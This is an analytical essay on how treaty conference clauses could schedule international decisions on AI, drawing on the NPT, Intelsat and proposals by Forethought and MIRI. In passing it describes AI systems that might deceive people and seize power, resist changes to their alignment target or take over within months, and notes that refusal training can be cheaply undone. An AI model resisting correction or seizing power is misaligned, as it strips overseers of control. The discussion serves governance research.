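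Winning the case might not have changed much for the Marshall Islands. It wanted an order requiring Britain to take all necessary steps within a year, including opening negotiations if nobody else did. Britain argued that a judgment would have no practical consequence, and it had a point, since it could have invited the other nuclear powers but not forced them to come. In February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT also take part.

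The other parties can also act without a court. They may suspend or end a treaty in response to a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Greece tried to justify its objection this way, but the only breach it could prove was the Macedonian army's use of a banned symbol, which had stopped in 2004. The other parties would have a better case than Greece did if a state refused to attend a conference meant to replace a treaty's main terms. But the threat to end the treaty would work only if the absent state valued it, and a state that stayed away to escape the treaty's limits might welcome its end.

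### Leaving before the conference

A state that does not want to attend can often leave the treaty instead of breaking its promise. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules. Courts also apply many of them as customary law to states outside the convention, such as the United States and France. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the others consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

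Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from "any obligation further to perform the treaty" from the day it takes effect, but does not cancel rights and obligations already created by carrying out the treaty. Suppose the lake treaty let its members leave at any time on twelve months' notice, instead of only after the conference. A state that gave notice at the end of year eight would leave at the end of year nine and have no duty to attend the conference in year ten. If it gave notice six months before the conference, it would still be a party when the conference opened, and new catch shares that took effect at once would bind it for its last six months. If it skipped a conference it had a duty to attend and then withdrew, it would remain responsible for the breach, but its neighbours could expect little more than a declaration that it had breached the treaty.

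The exit clause can therefore matter more than the conference clause. Japan lawfully ended the naval limits by giving notice, and the United States left the Paris Agreement the same way. The Antarctic instruments, by contrast, allow withdrawal only after an amendment has stalled. Once a state has left, general international law is unlikely to require it to resume negotiations. Bolivia argued that the UN Charter obliged Chile to negotiate, but the International Court of Justice held that the Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully and lets them choose the method.

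A state that cannot withdraw in time may argue that circumstances have changed too much for its promise to hold. Binder, in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, describes how treaties tend to "freeze" the law when states adopt them, while customary law follows what states actually do. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows the argument only in narrow conditions. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot use the argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or rely on a change that its own breach produced.

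These conditions make the plea very hard to use against a conference clause. Parties often promise a later conference because they expect circumstances to change, so the clause is evidence that they foresaw change. Sending a delegation also doesn't become more burdensome as a state grows stronger. The plea has more force against a duty to accept a majority's decision, if obeying would now burden a state far more than anyone imagined at signing. Even then, a court would probably reject it. In 1997 Hungary argued that the fall of communism and new environmental knowledge, among other changes, had released it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The Court disagreed and held that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

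### Making an early exit less useful

A long notice period forces a state to decide whether to withdraw well before the conference, when it might not know what the others will propose or how they will vote. If the lake treaty required three years' notice, a state would have to give it by the end of year six to be out before the conference in year ten. It would also have to respect its old share during those three years, while its neighbours bargained with it or prepared for its departure. But a government that is sure it wants to leave can give notice early enough, so drafters who want every party to attend have to bar withdrawal until the conference has closed.

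They can also make some duties survive withdrawal. Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the lake states could add that a party which leaves must still attend the conference and keep to its provisional share until then. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, requires a state that leaves to protect existing foreign investments for another twenty years, and investors used this rule to bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016.

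Under the Rome Statute, a state that leaves the International Criminal Court keeps the obligations that arose while it was a member. The Philippines left in 2019. In 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, over killings that allegedly took place while the country was a member. His successor's government had earlier refused to cooperate with the court, but by the time of the arrest he had fallen out with that government.

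The investors did not need the Italian government's goodwill, because the treaty let them take Italy to arbitration. If a duty to attend a conference survived a state's withdrawal, enforcing it would depend on goodwill, as the Philippine arrest did, unless the clause giving a court jurisdiction also survived. Drafters could more easily extend a duty to attend past withdrawal than a duty to accept the result. Attending is a small burden for a departing state, but a state that expects to be outvoted would probably refuse to sign a treaty that bound it to the others' decision even after it had left.

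## Scheduled conferences in proposals and agreements on AI

Forethought's draft AGI treaty has no exit clause, so the general rules of the Vienna Convention would decide whether a member could leave before the treaty's lasting terms were due. The draft also leaves open several other parts of a conference clause. Its author, Will MacAskill, is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and wrote them mainly to test whether such a project could work. The draft is still unusual among AI proposals in setting a date for replacing its own terms.

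### A deadline without a conference

The draft has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless it gave them permission.

Lasting terms are due within five years of the arrival of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. An expert committee would date the arrival if necessary. If it dated the arrival to 2030, the terms would be due by 2035.

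The draft has no rule on who appoints the committee. A government that liked the interim terms would want sceptics on it. Forethought's definition covers essentially all economically useful tasks, so the committee could argue for years about the last few occupations. The 2045 date limits this delay, but it is a long way off.

The draft also does not specify who must convene the members, what they must discuss, or what happens if they miss the deadline. The interim Intelsat agreement, on which MacAskill modelled the project, had a convenor and a default for a missed deadline. Without a default, members could argue about whether the old terms continue or lapse, as the NPT's parties might have in 1995. The United States would keep its majority if the terms continued, so it would have little reason to hurry. A lapse would also end the ban on training advanced models outside the project, perhaps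 when the ban is most needed.

### What 52 per cent of the votes would mean

Under MacAskill's proposal, members would decide some questions about the AI's values before the definitive arrangements. From the start, they would vote on constraints on the AI's "constitution", the document that sets out how it should behave. One example is a rule against making the AI loyal to a single country or person. These constraints, like amendments to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated according to equity.

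| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members, including companies | 23% |

If every share carries a vote, the United States can block any of these decisions alone, because the others hold only 48 per cent, but it cannot pass one alone. With all eight other founders it reaches 67 per cent, which is barely enough, and they would fall short if one founder with an average holding refused. The United States could also do without the other founders by winning about 15 of the remaining 33 percentage points.

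The result changes if only voting shares count. Companies may buy equity but not vote, and some of the 23 per cent would be unsold at first. Until other countries bought some of it, the votes would add up to 77, and 52 is 67.5 per cent of 77. The United States could then, by itself, set the constraints on the AI's values and amend the treaty to postpone the deadline. It would lose this power once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. The draft does not specify which way to count.

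The note that accompanies the draft adds a safeguard missing from the treaty text: the most important decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision. This rule best protects the smaller founders, and a negotiator who copied only the treaty text would leave it out.

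MacAskill would also give those founders some physical control. The leaders of every founding member would have access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would encrypt its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These controls might do more than votes to bring the United States to a later negotiation, since its partners would hold something it needed. But the partners would have to keep that control for up to five years after AGI, and the United States would have time to build its own data centres or disable the switches.

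### A convention before anyone is far ahead

MacAskill's other proposal would start the bargaining earlier. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes it as an international convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. It would work as follows:

1. A panel of leading experts decides when the explosion has begun. It uses AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines, but the decision is the panel's own.
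2. The United States, which has committed itself in advance, pauses frontier AI development for one month and convenes the convention for that month.
3. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggression such as stealing model weights. MacAskill has China and some European countries chiefly in mind. Their delegates could contribute, but the United States would probably have the final say.
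4. The delegates draft a series of treaties.

The subjects include limits on further AI development, new weapons, and the ownership of resources on Earth and in space that AI would make valuable. Delegates would also discuss how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, how people would keep economic power without jobs, and what rights digital beings should have. The values that AI should serve are not on the list, although delegates could add unforeseen subjects.

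MacAskill wants the panel to act before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest, while threats to withhold chip-making equipment, or even to retaliate with nuclear weapons, are still effective. But he also wants it to wait until politicians can see that an intelligence explosion is near and AI systems can help delegates deliberate. There may be no moment that meets both conditions, because the evidence that convinces politicians could be one country's sudden lead.

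MacAskill argues that even the leading country would have reasons to pause. Its rivals would be less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack it, its political leaders may fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own position, and it would lose little by stopping for a month. These reasons are convincing for the pause if the leader is well ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up with a paused United States. A month would use up about a sixth of that lead. The reasons are less convincing for the treaties, which might bind the leader for decades. A government could attend the conference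 for the whole month and then sign nothing important.

Even if the United States signed, it might soon be so powerful that nobody could hold it to its word. MacAskill replies that it might keep the agreements anyway, and that the delegates could build in enforcement, for example by moving further AI development into an international project. The first reply is little more than a hope, because it assumes away the commitment problem. The second is much better, because an international project would give other countries a share in the source of the new power while they could still bargain for one. But the delegates would have to agree on the project within the month, and Forethought accepts that it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

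The plan also depends on how fast AI develops. If it went from the threshold to the height of the explosion in days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late. MacAskill thinks this very unlikely and expects the change to take months or a few years. He also suggests that governments could agree beforehand to start the pause automatically. This would address the delay before the convention, but countries would still need time to ratify its treaties afterwards. Intelsat's members needed four years to negotiate and ratify one treaty about satellites. AI might help delegates draft ten treaties in a month, but legislatures would still be debating them after development had resumed. MacAskill allows for a longer convention, which governments would almost certainly need.

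Critics could also accuse him of shifting responsibility to a later convention, since governments could start regulating these matters now. He considers regulating now the most compelling alternative to his plan, but argues that governments which do so will have less help from AI, less idea of what is coming and less public support. He also argues that a planned convention would encourage early work, much as drafters often prepare most of a constitution before the constitutional convention meets. The negotiations on aggression partly support him, because the experts made their best progress with a conference approaching. But those experts knew roughly when the conference would be, while governments waiting for a panel to announce that a threshold had been reached would not. Governments that doubted it would ever be reached would have little reason to prepare. The plan would be stronger if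 it set a latest date for the convention, as his draft treaty does, but one much sooner than 2045.

### A ban with a review every three years

MIRI's researchers want to prevent an intelligence explosion rather than convene delegates when one begins. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many for its R1 model. The coalition would also restrict research and monitor every large cluster of AI chips.

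The closing articles contain most of the parts of a conference clause:

- Duration: the agreement has no end date.
- Amendment: an Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, amends the agreement by consensus. Other parties may recommend changes, but the council does not have to adopt them.
- Review: the council must convene a review conference three years after the agreement enters into force, and another every three years after that. It must invite all the parties.
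- Withdrawal: a party may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment.

After a state withdrew, the remaining parties could still act against it if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could use sabotage or military force.

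The requirement to hold the conference is firm because it sets a date and names a convenor, but the conference's mandate is weak. It assesses how the agreement is operating, in wording taken almost directly from the NPT's review article, and cannot change anything. The parties could therefore meet on schedule for decades while two governments made all the important decisions.

The default and the exit rules are stronger. The ban continues whenever the United States and China disagree, and a state that leaves must first give up the equipment that would make leaving worthwhile. If the ban held, it would also ease the commitment problem, because no party could use superintelligence to overpower the others while they waited. Whether it holds depends on inspectors finding secret projects and on governments believing the threat of force, which is hard to believe when the offender is the United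 States or China.

Scher and colleagues put their conditions for ending the ban in the commentary and leave the details open. The conditions include a field of alignment research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls against misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the AI. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The review conference is not specifically required to check whether these conditions hold. Changing the ban's purpose requires consensus in the council, so either founding government could keep the ban in place however much progress the researchers made.

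None of the conditions concerns the values that a superintelligence should serve, and none of the agreement's fifteen articles, as MIRI's *Summary* describes them, schedules a discussion of values. A differently organised version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders. This draft provides for a yearly conference, at which each party has one vote, and a review in Geneva every three years, but any single party could block an amendment.

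Its drafters explain that they left out a shared vision of AI's future because agreeing on one seemed "an extra difficult step". They suggest that world leaders could unite behind the ban and negotiate about the future separately. Signatories would not have to settle their moral differences first, which makes the ban easier to sign, but they would have no duty to settle them later. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a deadline for lasting arrangements but doesn't provide for a conference to agree on them, while MIRI's schedules regular conferences but doesn't put values on their agenda.

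### A place for reflection, but no date

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) recommends a treaty built like the 1992 climate convention. States would first agree on broad aims and create a conference of the parties, then negotiate separate protocols so that a dispute about one subject need not hold up the others.

One of the nine proposed protocols would promote "inclusive global reflection" on questions raised by AGI and sentient AI. Another would help states make legitimate decisions about AI that affect everyone. The wider discussion covers questions such as when people should hand oversight of critical systems to AI, and what rights AI systems would have if they gained moral and legal standing.

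Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a protocol on public safety, because the danger is urgent and governments share an interest in avoiding it. That order is reasonable, but they set no date for the protocol on reflection, so the parties to an AI convention could keep postponing a debate on values, as the climate parties have done with their second adequacy review.

They also argue that governments are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share AI's gains if it is made before the gains arrive. Governments may well accept such a promise while none knows who will win, but the commitment problem makes it doubtful that the winner would honour it.

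### What governments have scheduled so far

By December 2026, governments had agreed to talk about AI regularly, but not to decide by any date what values it should serve. The table compares two existing forums with the framework that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for in November.

| | When states meet | Is attendance binding? | Is the agenda binding? | Are decisions binding? |
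|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 in Geneva; May 2027 in New York | No | No, it has broad themes for discussion | No |
| Conference of the parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention | When necessary, or on request | Parties must consult periodically, but the treaty sets no interval | Partly, since the treaty lists subjects for consultation | No, and an amendment needs every party's acceptance |
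| Guterres's proposed framework | No negotiating conference scheduled | No | No, he has only suggested contents | No |

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in 2025 through a resolution that cannot compel governments to take part. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) describes the first session as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants discussed AI's risks and opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human oversight. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI. So the Dialogue includes many governments that a treaty among the leading AI powers would leave out, but it gives them nothing to decide. The United Nations' *From AI to 'killer robots'* lists the second session for May 2027.

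The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention is a binding treaty that states outside Europe can also join, and its conference of the parties may consider amendments. The Council's Secretary General convenes the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if the Council's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties requests it. A minority of parties that wanted to reopen a question could not force a meeting alone. Any party can leave on about three months' notice.

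The convention also comes closer than the other two to requiring deliberation about values. Under Article 19, each party must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI, including their ethical implications, are publicly discussed "as appropriate". But each country would hold its own discussion, with no set date and no duty to share the results with the others. A government could comply by holding a few consultations on questions it chose itself.

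Guterres made his call on 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants states to develop the framework within a year. A Secretary-General can propose such a deadline but cannot impose it, and states that miss it will not have broken a commitment.

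Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the Global Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel on AI to work towards the framework. The Dialogue's only scheduled session before the year runs out is in May, so governments would have to do most of the negotiating elsewhere. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press them.

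## Whether such a clause could oblige a global deliberation on AI values

None of these AI proposals combines a dated conference, a question about values and a rule for what happens if the conference fails. A clause that combined them might read:

> 1. The Depositary shall convene a conference of all the Parties on 1 June 2028, or sixty days after one-third of the Expert Panel finds that AI has doubled the pace of AI research at any developer, whichever comes first.
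> 2. The conference shall decide (a) whether AI systems may own property or vote; (b) who may settle other star systems, and on what terms; and (c) who may change the alignment target of the most capable AI systems, and how.
> 3. It shall decide each question separately, by a vote of two-thirds of all the Parties. Its decisions bind every Party without further ratification. If it leaves a question undecided, it shall meet again within a year.
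> 4. Until the conference decides a question, no Party shall take or permit the steps listed for that question in Annex A.
> 5. A Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but only after the conference's first session has closed. Paragraph 4 continues to bind a Party that has withdrawn.

Annex A would list steps that later governments could hardly undo. Under (a), it might list giving AI systems the vote, since they could then vote down any attempt to take it back, and training them to deny that they have interests, which would make it harder to tell whether they do. Under (b), the annex would ban the launch of probes able to settle other star systems. Under (c), it would ban any AI system whose alignment target nobody can change.

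### A date, a threshold, or whichever comes first

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce, but drafters have to base it on a forecast, and forecasts of AI have been changing quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

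The group's forecast moved further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A drafter who chose June 2028 in August as a comfortably early date would have had reason to think it too late by November.

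A capability threshold moves with the technology, but somebody has to measure whether it has been reached. The biggest influence on the November forecast was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic, a leading developer, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. On these figures, even an honest panel could not be sure whether progress had already passed a threshold of twice the earlier speed. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and both it and its government may prefer the panel to reach that finding late.

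The model clause lets a third of the panel start the conference because delegates who meet a year too early can adjourn and meet again, but after a year's delay the questions may already be settled. Combining this threshold with a latest date, as MacAskill's draft treaty does, is better than using either alone, though it does not help if AI changes so fast that sixty days' notice is too long.

### Three questions a conference could decide

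A conference that had to agree on "AI values" could do so quickly by adopting a phrase, and developers could even use it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers compared models trained on a fairly detailed constitution with models given a single principle, roughly that AI should do what is "good for humanity". The models with the vague principle behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings.

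But people who accept the phrase may want different things from it. The same article describes a public exercise in which participants fell into two groups that strongly disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights and whether it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. If delegates adopted the phrase without resolving these disagreements, the developers would settle them in training.

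*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) warns that the more detailed an AI constitution is, the more it appears to settle questions that the public should still be debating. It also points out that Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but does not govern the models the company supplies to the US Department of Defense. A conference decision would therefore have to name the systems it covers, including military ones.

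The three questions in the model clause are narrow enough for delegates to answer and for an inspector to check the answer.

- Property and votes for AI systems: the conference can answer yes or no to each right. The question is partly about safety. Forethought suggests that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people and seize power, but would also start from a stronger position if they tried.
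- Settlement of other stars: the conference can allot shares, require licences or extend the ban. Forethought expects a settled star system to be fairly easy to defend, so the first arrivals might keep it indefinitely.
- Control of the alignment target: the conference can name a body and a voting rule. This would not settle what the most capable systems should value, but it would settle who may reopen the subject.

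The third answer matters most if the delegates get the others wrong. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), a constitution that is too rigid comes to misrepresent its society as values shift, and so loses its legitimacy. A conference that made its conclusions permanent would have the same problem, however well it had deliberated.

### Who could block a decision

Suppose that sixty states join the treaty and each has one vote.

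| Decision rule | Votes needed | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | None, but no party may formally object | 1 |
| Two-thirds of all parties | 40 | 21 |
| Majority of all parties | 31 | 30 |

If decisions required consensus, the leading AI power could block any of them, and so could a small state acting on its behalf. Under a two-thirds rule, the leading power would need twenty allies to block a decision, though some could help by staying away, as under the NPT's extension clause. A simple majority rule would be the hardest to obstruct, but it would let 31 governments overrule 29 on whether machines can hold rights, and many of the 29 might refuse to accept the result.

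Two-thirds seems the best of the three, with a separate vote on each question so that a deadlock over rights does not delay a decision on space. But the rule would mainly restrain smaller states. In 2017 most members of the International Criminal Court hesitated to outvote France and Britain over aggression, and governments would be even warier of outvoting a country that controlled superintelligence. Drafters could offer that country a formal veto to get it to sign, but the history of the UN Charter suggests that other governments would then put little work into the conference. Without a veto, the country could still ignore a decision, but it would have to do so openly.

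A minority that blocks a decision gets the default outcome, so the decision rule cannot be judged without it.

### What applies until the conference decides

In the earlier bargaining example, the interim terms give A 58 out of 100 and B 42. As A's strength rises from 0.6 to 0.95, A's fallback rises from 48 to 76 and B's falls from 32 to 4.

If the interim terms lapse when the conference fails, the parties are left with these fallbacks. At first both would lose by this, so both have reason to settle. But once A's strength passes 0.725, its fallback is worth more than its 58, and it would welcome a failed conference. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions for AI should need reauthorisation after some period. This protects well against an institution that has grown too powerful, but works badly when the institution's rules restrain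 its most powerful member, because that member can escape them by preventing agreement.

If the interim terms continue, A keeps its 58 for as long as it likes and can demand more once it is strong enough to leave. The United States had a similar guarantee under the interim Intelsat agreement, but the members expected the American lead to shrink. The interim terms of an AI treaty would probably let the leader keep improving its systems and so strengthen its position.

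A standing ban on irreversible steps gives both A and B a reason to reach a decision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends the general approach of keeping options open by delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path. Suppose the banned steps are worth 10 of the 100. Until the conference decides, only 90 is available, and dividing it in the same proportions gives A 52.2 and B 37.8. Both do better than their fallbacks at signing, but both would gain from a decision.

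The ban also makes leaving more attractive to A, which now does better outside the treaty once its strength passes about 0.65. If the banned steps were worth more than about 17, A's share would fall below 48 and it would leave at once. So the list in Annex A has to be short. The treaty also has to slow A's growth, for example by limiting the training of more powerful systems, as Scher and colleagues propose.

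| If the conference has not decided | A and B receive | A prefers to leave when its strength passes | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interim terms lapse | Their fallbacks: 48 and 32 at first, 76 and 4 later | Does not apply, as the terms have ended | A |
| The interim terms continue | 58 and 42 | 0.725 | A, which loses nothing by waiting and can demand more later |
| A ban applies, but A keeps growing stronger | 52.2 and 37.8 | About 0.65 | A, after a short period in which both lose |
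| A ban applies, and A's strength stays at 0.6 | 52.2 and 37.8 | It never gets that far | Neither |

The model clause therefore needs a limit on training alongside paragraph 4, because without one the ban could do more harm than good. Even with a limit, the numbers don't account for governments that want the ban for its own sake. Twenty-one states that opposed settling space on principle could keep it closed forever by voting against every proposal. The numbers also don't account for the AI systems, which are not parties to the treaty. If some of them turn out to have interests that matter, they would suffer much of the harm from a long wait without rights.

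### Whether there would be enough time

How much a conference can do depends on how long the transition lasts. In Forethought's main scenario, AI compresses a century of technological progress into less than a decade, so a slow transition might take about ten years. A medium one might take around twenty months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, where AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. At that rate, the same change would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

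The November forecast makes a faster transition plausible. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. This could happen only a few months after AI replaces the best AI researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of the short forecasts.

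The table shows whether earlier preparations would have fitted into each kind of transition if they had begun when it did.

| Process | Time it took | Slow: ten years | Medium: twenty months | Fast: six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory meetings for the 1995 NPT conference | About two years | Yes | No | No |
| Working group on aggression, up to the Kampala conference | About seven years | Yes | No | No |
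| Intelsat, from the first conference to new terms in force | Four years | Yes | No | No |
| MacAskill's proposed convention | One month, without ratification | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it starts at once |

In a slow transition, ordinary diplomacy could work. In a medium one, governments could finish only if they began well before the trigger. They could set up a working group as soon as they signed, much as the Court's members set one up years before Kampala, and give the conference drafts to choose between. They could also avoid the time ratification took for Intelsat and the climate treaties. The NPT's 1995 extension needed no new ratification because governments had already accepted the conference's power to decide by joining the treaty. Paragraph 3 of the model clause copies this arrangement, though legislatures may be reluctant to approve decisions they have not seen.

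In a fast transition, a month might be enough for a conference to extend a ban but hardly enough to decide what rights AI systems should have, so most of the protection would have to come from the default outcome. This is one more argument for a limit on training, which could slow the transition. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, mainly because they think companies are not on track to align such systems.

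### What the earlier treaties did not have to deal with

In most of the earlier cases, the strongest party still needed something from the others. Intelsat needed ground stations, and the nuclear powers needed other states not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state with superintelligence might need very little. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, which works only if the state that broke it still cares about those dealings. A dominant state might not care about them, so the prospect of punishment might not deter it.

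Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem. A government may sign sincerely and then change its aims as it nears dominance, or voters may replace it. In AI, a company could also change its aims, and the treaty would bind it only through its government.

One of Patell and Guest's remedies is to place something valuable under someone else's control. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. In the bargaining example, A at a strength of 0.95 would gain 23.8 by leaving a treaty with a ban, so the chips would have to be worth more than that to A. Patell and Guest acknowledge that an amount that seems huge today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and that such a country might be able to take the chips back by force. The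 chips would have to make up a large part of the owner's total computing power and stay abroad until the conference had decided.

The other new difficulty is that AI may change the people who are supposed to deliberate. States have always tried to influence delegates, but Forethought warns that AI could give anyone an army of skilled lobbyists for any claim, true or false. People might also become stubborn and distrust even good arguments. Forethought cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. That is encouraging, but someone with worse aims could use the same ability. If most voters and officials have spent two years taking advice from a few companies' systems, they may already take those systems' values for granted when a conference begins.

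Leaders who entrench themselves for a short time can also use that time to entrench themselves for longer, which MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the events that are fairly likely to happen in our lifetimes and could have extremely long-lasting effects. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that such an institution could pursue the same values for millions of years by storing an exact record of them and checking later systems against it.

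Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can now cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. But most governments will not have the weights. The people who hold them could change the alignment target the night before the conference, and everyone else would need their help to change it afterwards. A much more capable system might also resist attempts to change it. The Antarctic Treaty could set aside territorial claims for decades because the continent stayed much as it was, but AI systems will be acting on their targets until the conference meets.

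### Reasons to expect better

AI could also solve problems that made earlier conferences fail. Governments often hide how far they would compromise, because admitting it weakens their position. Forethought suggests that they could send AI delegates that exchange this information, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes AI negotiators that disclose their values to each other and look for terms each side could justify to the other. The paper lists catching negotiators that falsely claim to have principles as an open problem. Until someone solves it, AI is likely to help more with disagreements about facts, such as whether a rival has trained a banned system, than with doubts about sincerity.

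Great wealth might make it easier to be generous. If AI raised the total in the example from 100 to 10,000, A could give B its promised 42 and lose less than half of one per cent of the total. This argument is strong when the parties are dividing goods, but weaker for the model clause's questions, because two states cannot both control the same alignment target, and no amount of wealth settles whether AI systems should vote. Greater wealth would also weaken penalties, because A would barely notice losing whatever it had pledged as security.

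Uncertainty about who will be ahead is a better reason for states to sign, as in Forethought's example of a guaranteed fifth of all power. In the bargaining example, suppose two equal states each have an even chance of ending up with 86 or 14. They lose nothing on average by promising to share equally, and neither risks being left with 14. Patell and Guest add that a worried rival may need less reassurance if it is unsure that AI can bring dominance, or if it expects to catch up.

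But this insurance is available only while nobody knows who will win, so states have to agree on it before they deliberate. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Fin Moorhouse notes that preventing all early agreements would sacrifice deals that depend on shared uncertainty. The answer may be for states to fix guaranteed shares of wealth and security now, while they still want insurance, and leave to the conference the questions they expect to understand better later.

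Fear of an accident could keep states in such a deal for a while. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rivals that have agreed to slow down. Each weighs how much cheating would raise its chance of winning against how much it would raise the risk of a catastrophe for both. Suppose a state values winning at 100, losing at 20 and catastrophe at zero. Under the agreement it has an even chance of winning, so keeping the agreement is worth 60. If cheating raised that chance to 70 per cent, cheating would be worth 76 before any added risk. The state should keep the agreement only if it thinks cheating would add more than about 21 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Christiano might well put the risk that high, but many of the sceptics would not, and a single sceptical government could be enough to restart the race.

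### Building the promise into AI systems

If nobody can make the strongest state keep its promise, perhaps its AI systems could refuse to help break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. In its simplest version, an agent would take several steps before accepting a goal or acting on one:

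1. It looks for treaty provisions that the goal or plan might breach.
2. It works through the plausible interpretations of each provision.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as rulings by a tribunal set up under the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely a breach is and refuses if the risk is above an agreed level.

Under the model clause, such an agent would refuse if an official told it to plan the launch of settlement probes before the conference. The main attraction is that the promise would still bind A after A had grown too strong for B to resist. Forethought describes a related possibility, in which two countries verifiably limit their automated armies to actions an agreement allows, or have a third party's "treaty bots" enforce it.

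Developers already write something similar into the instructions they train AI systems on. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification, a document much like an AI constitution, that tells the system to prefer caution when consequences may be irreversible, even if it must "accept a worse expected outcome". This would help against a reckless launch. It would do less to protect a conference, because a government can keep postponing a meeting six months at a time without ever doing anything that looks irreversible.

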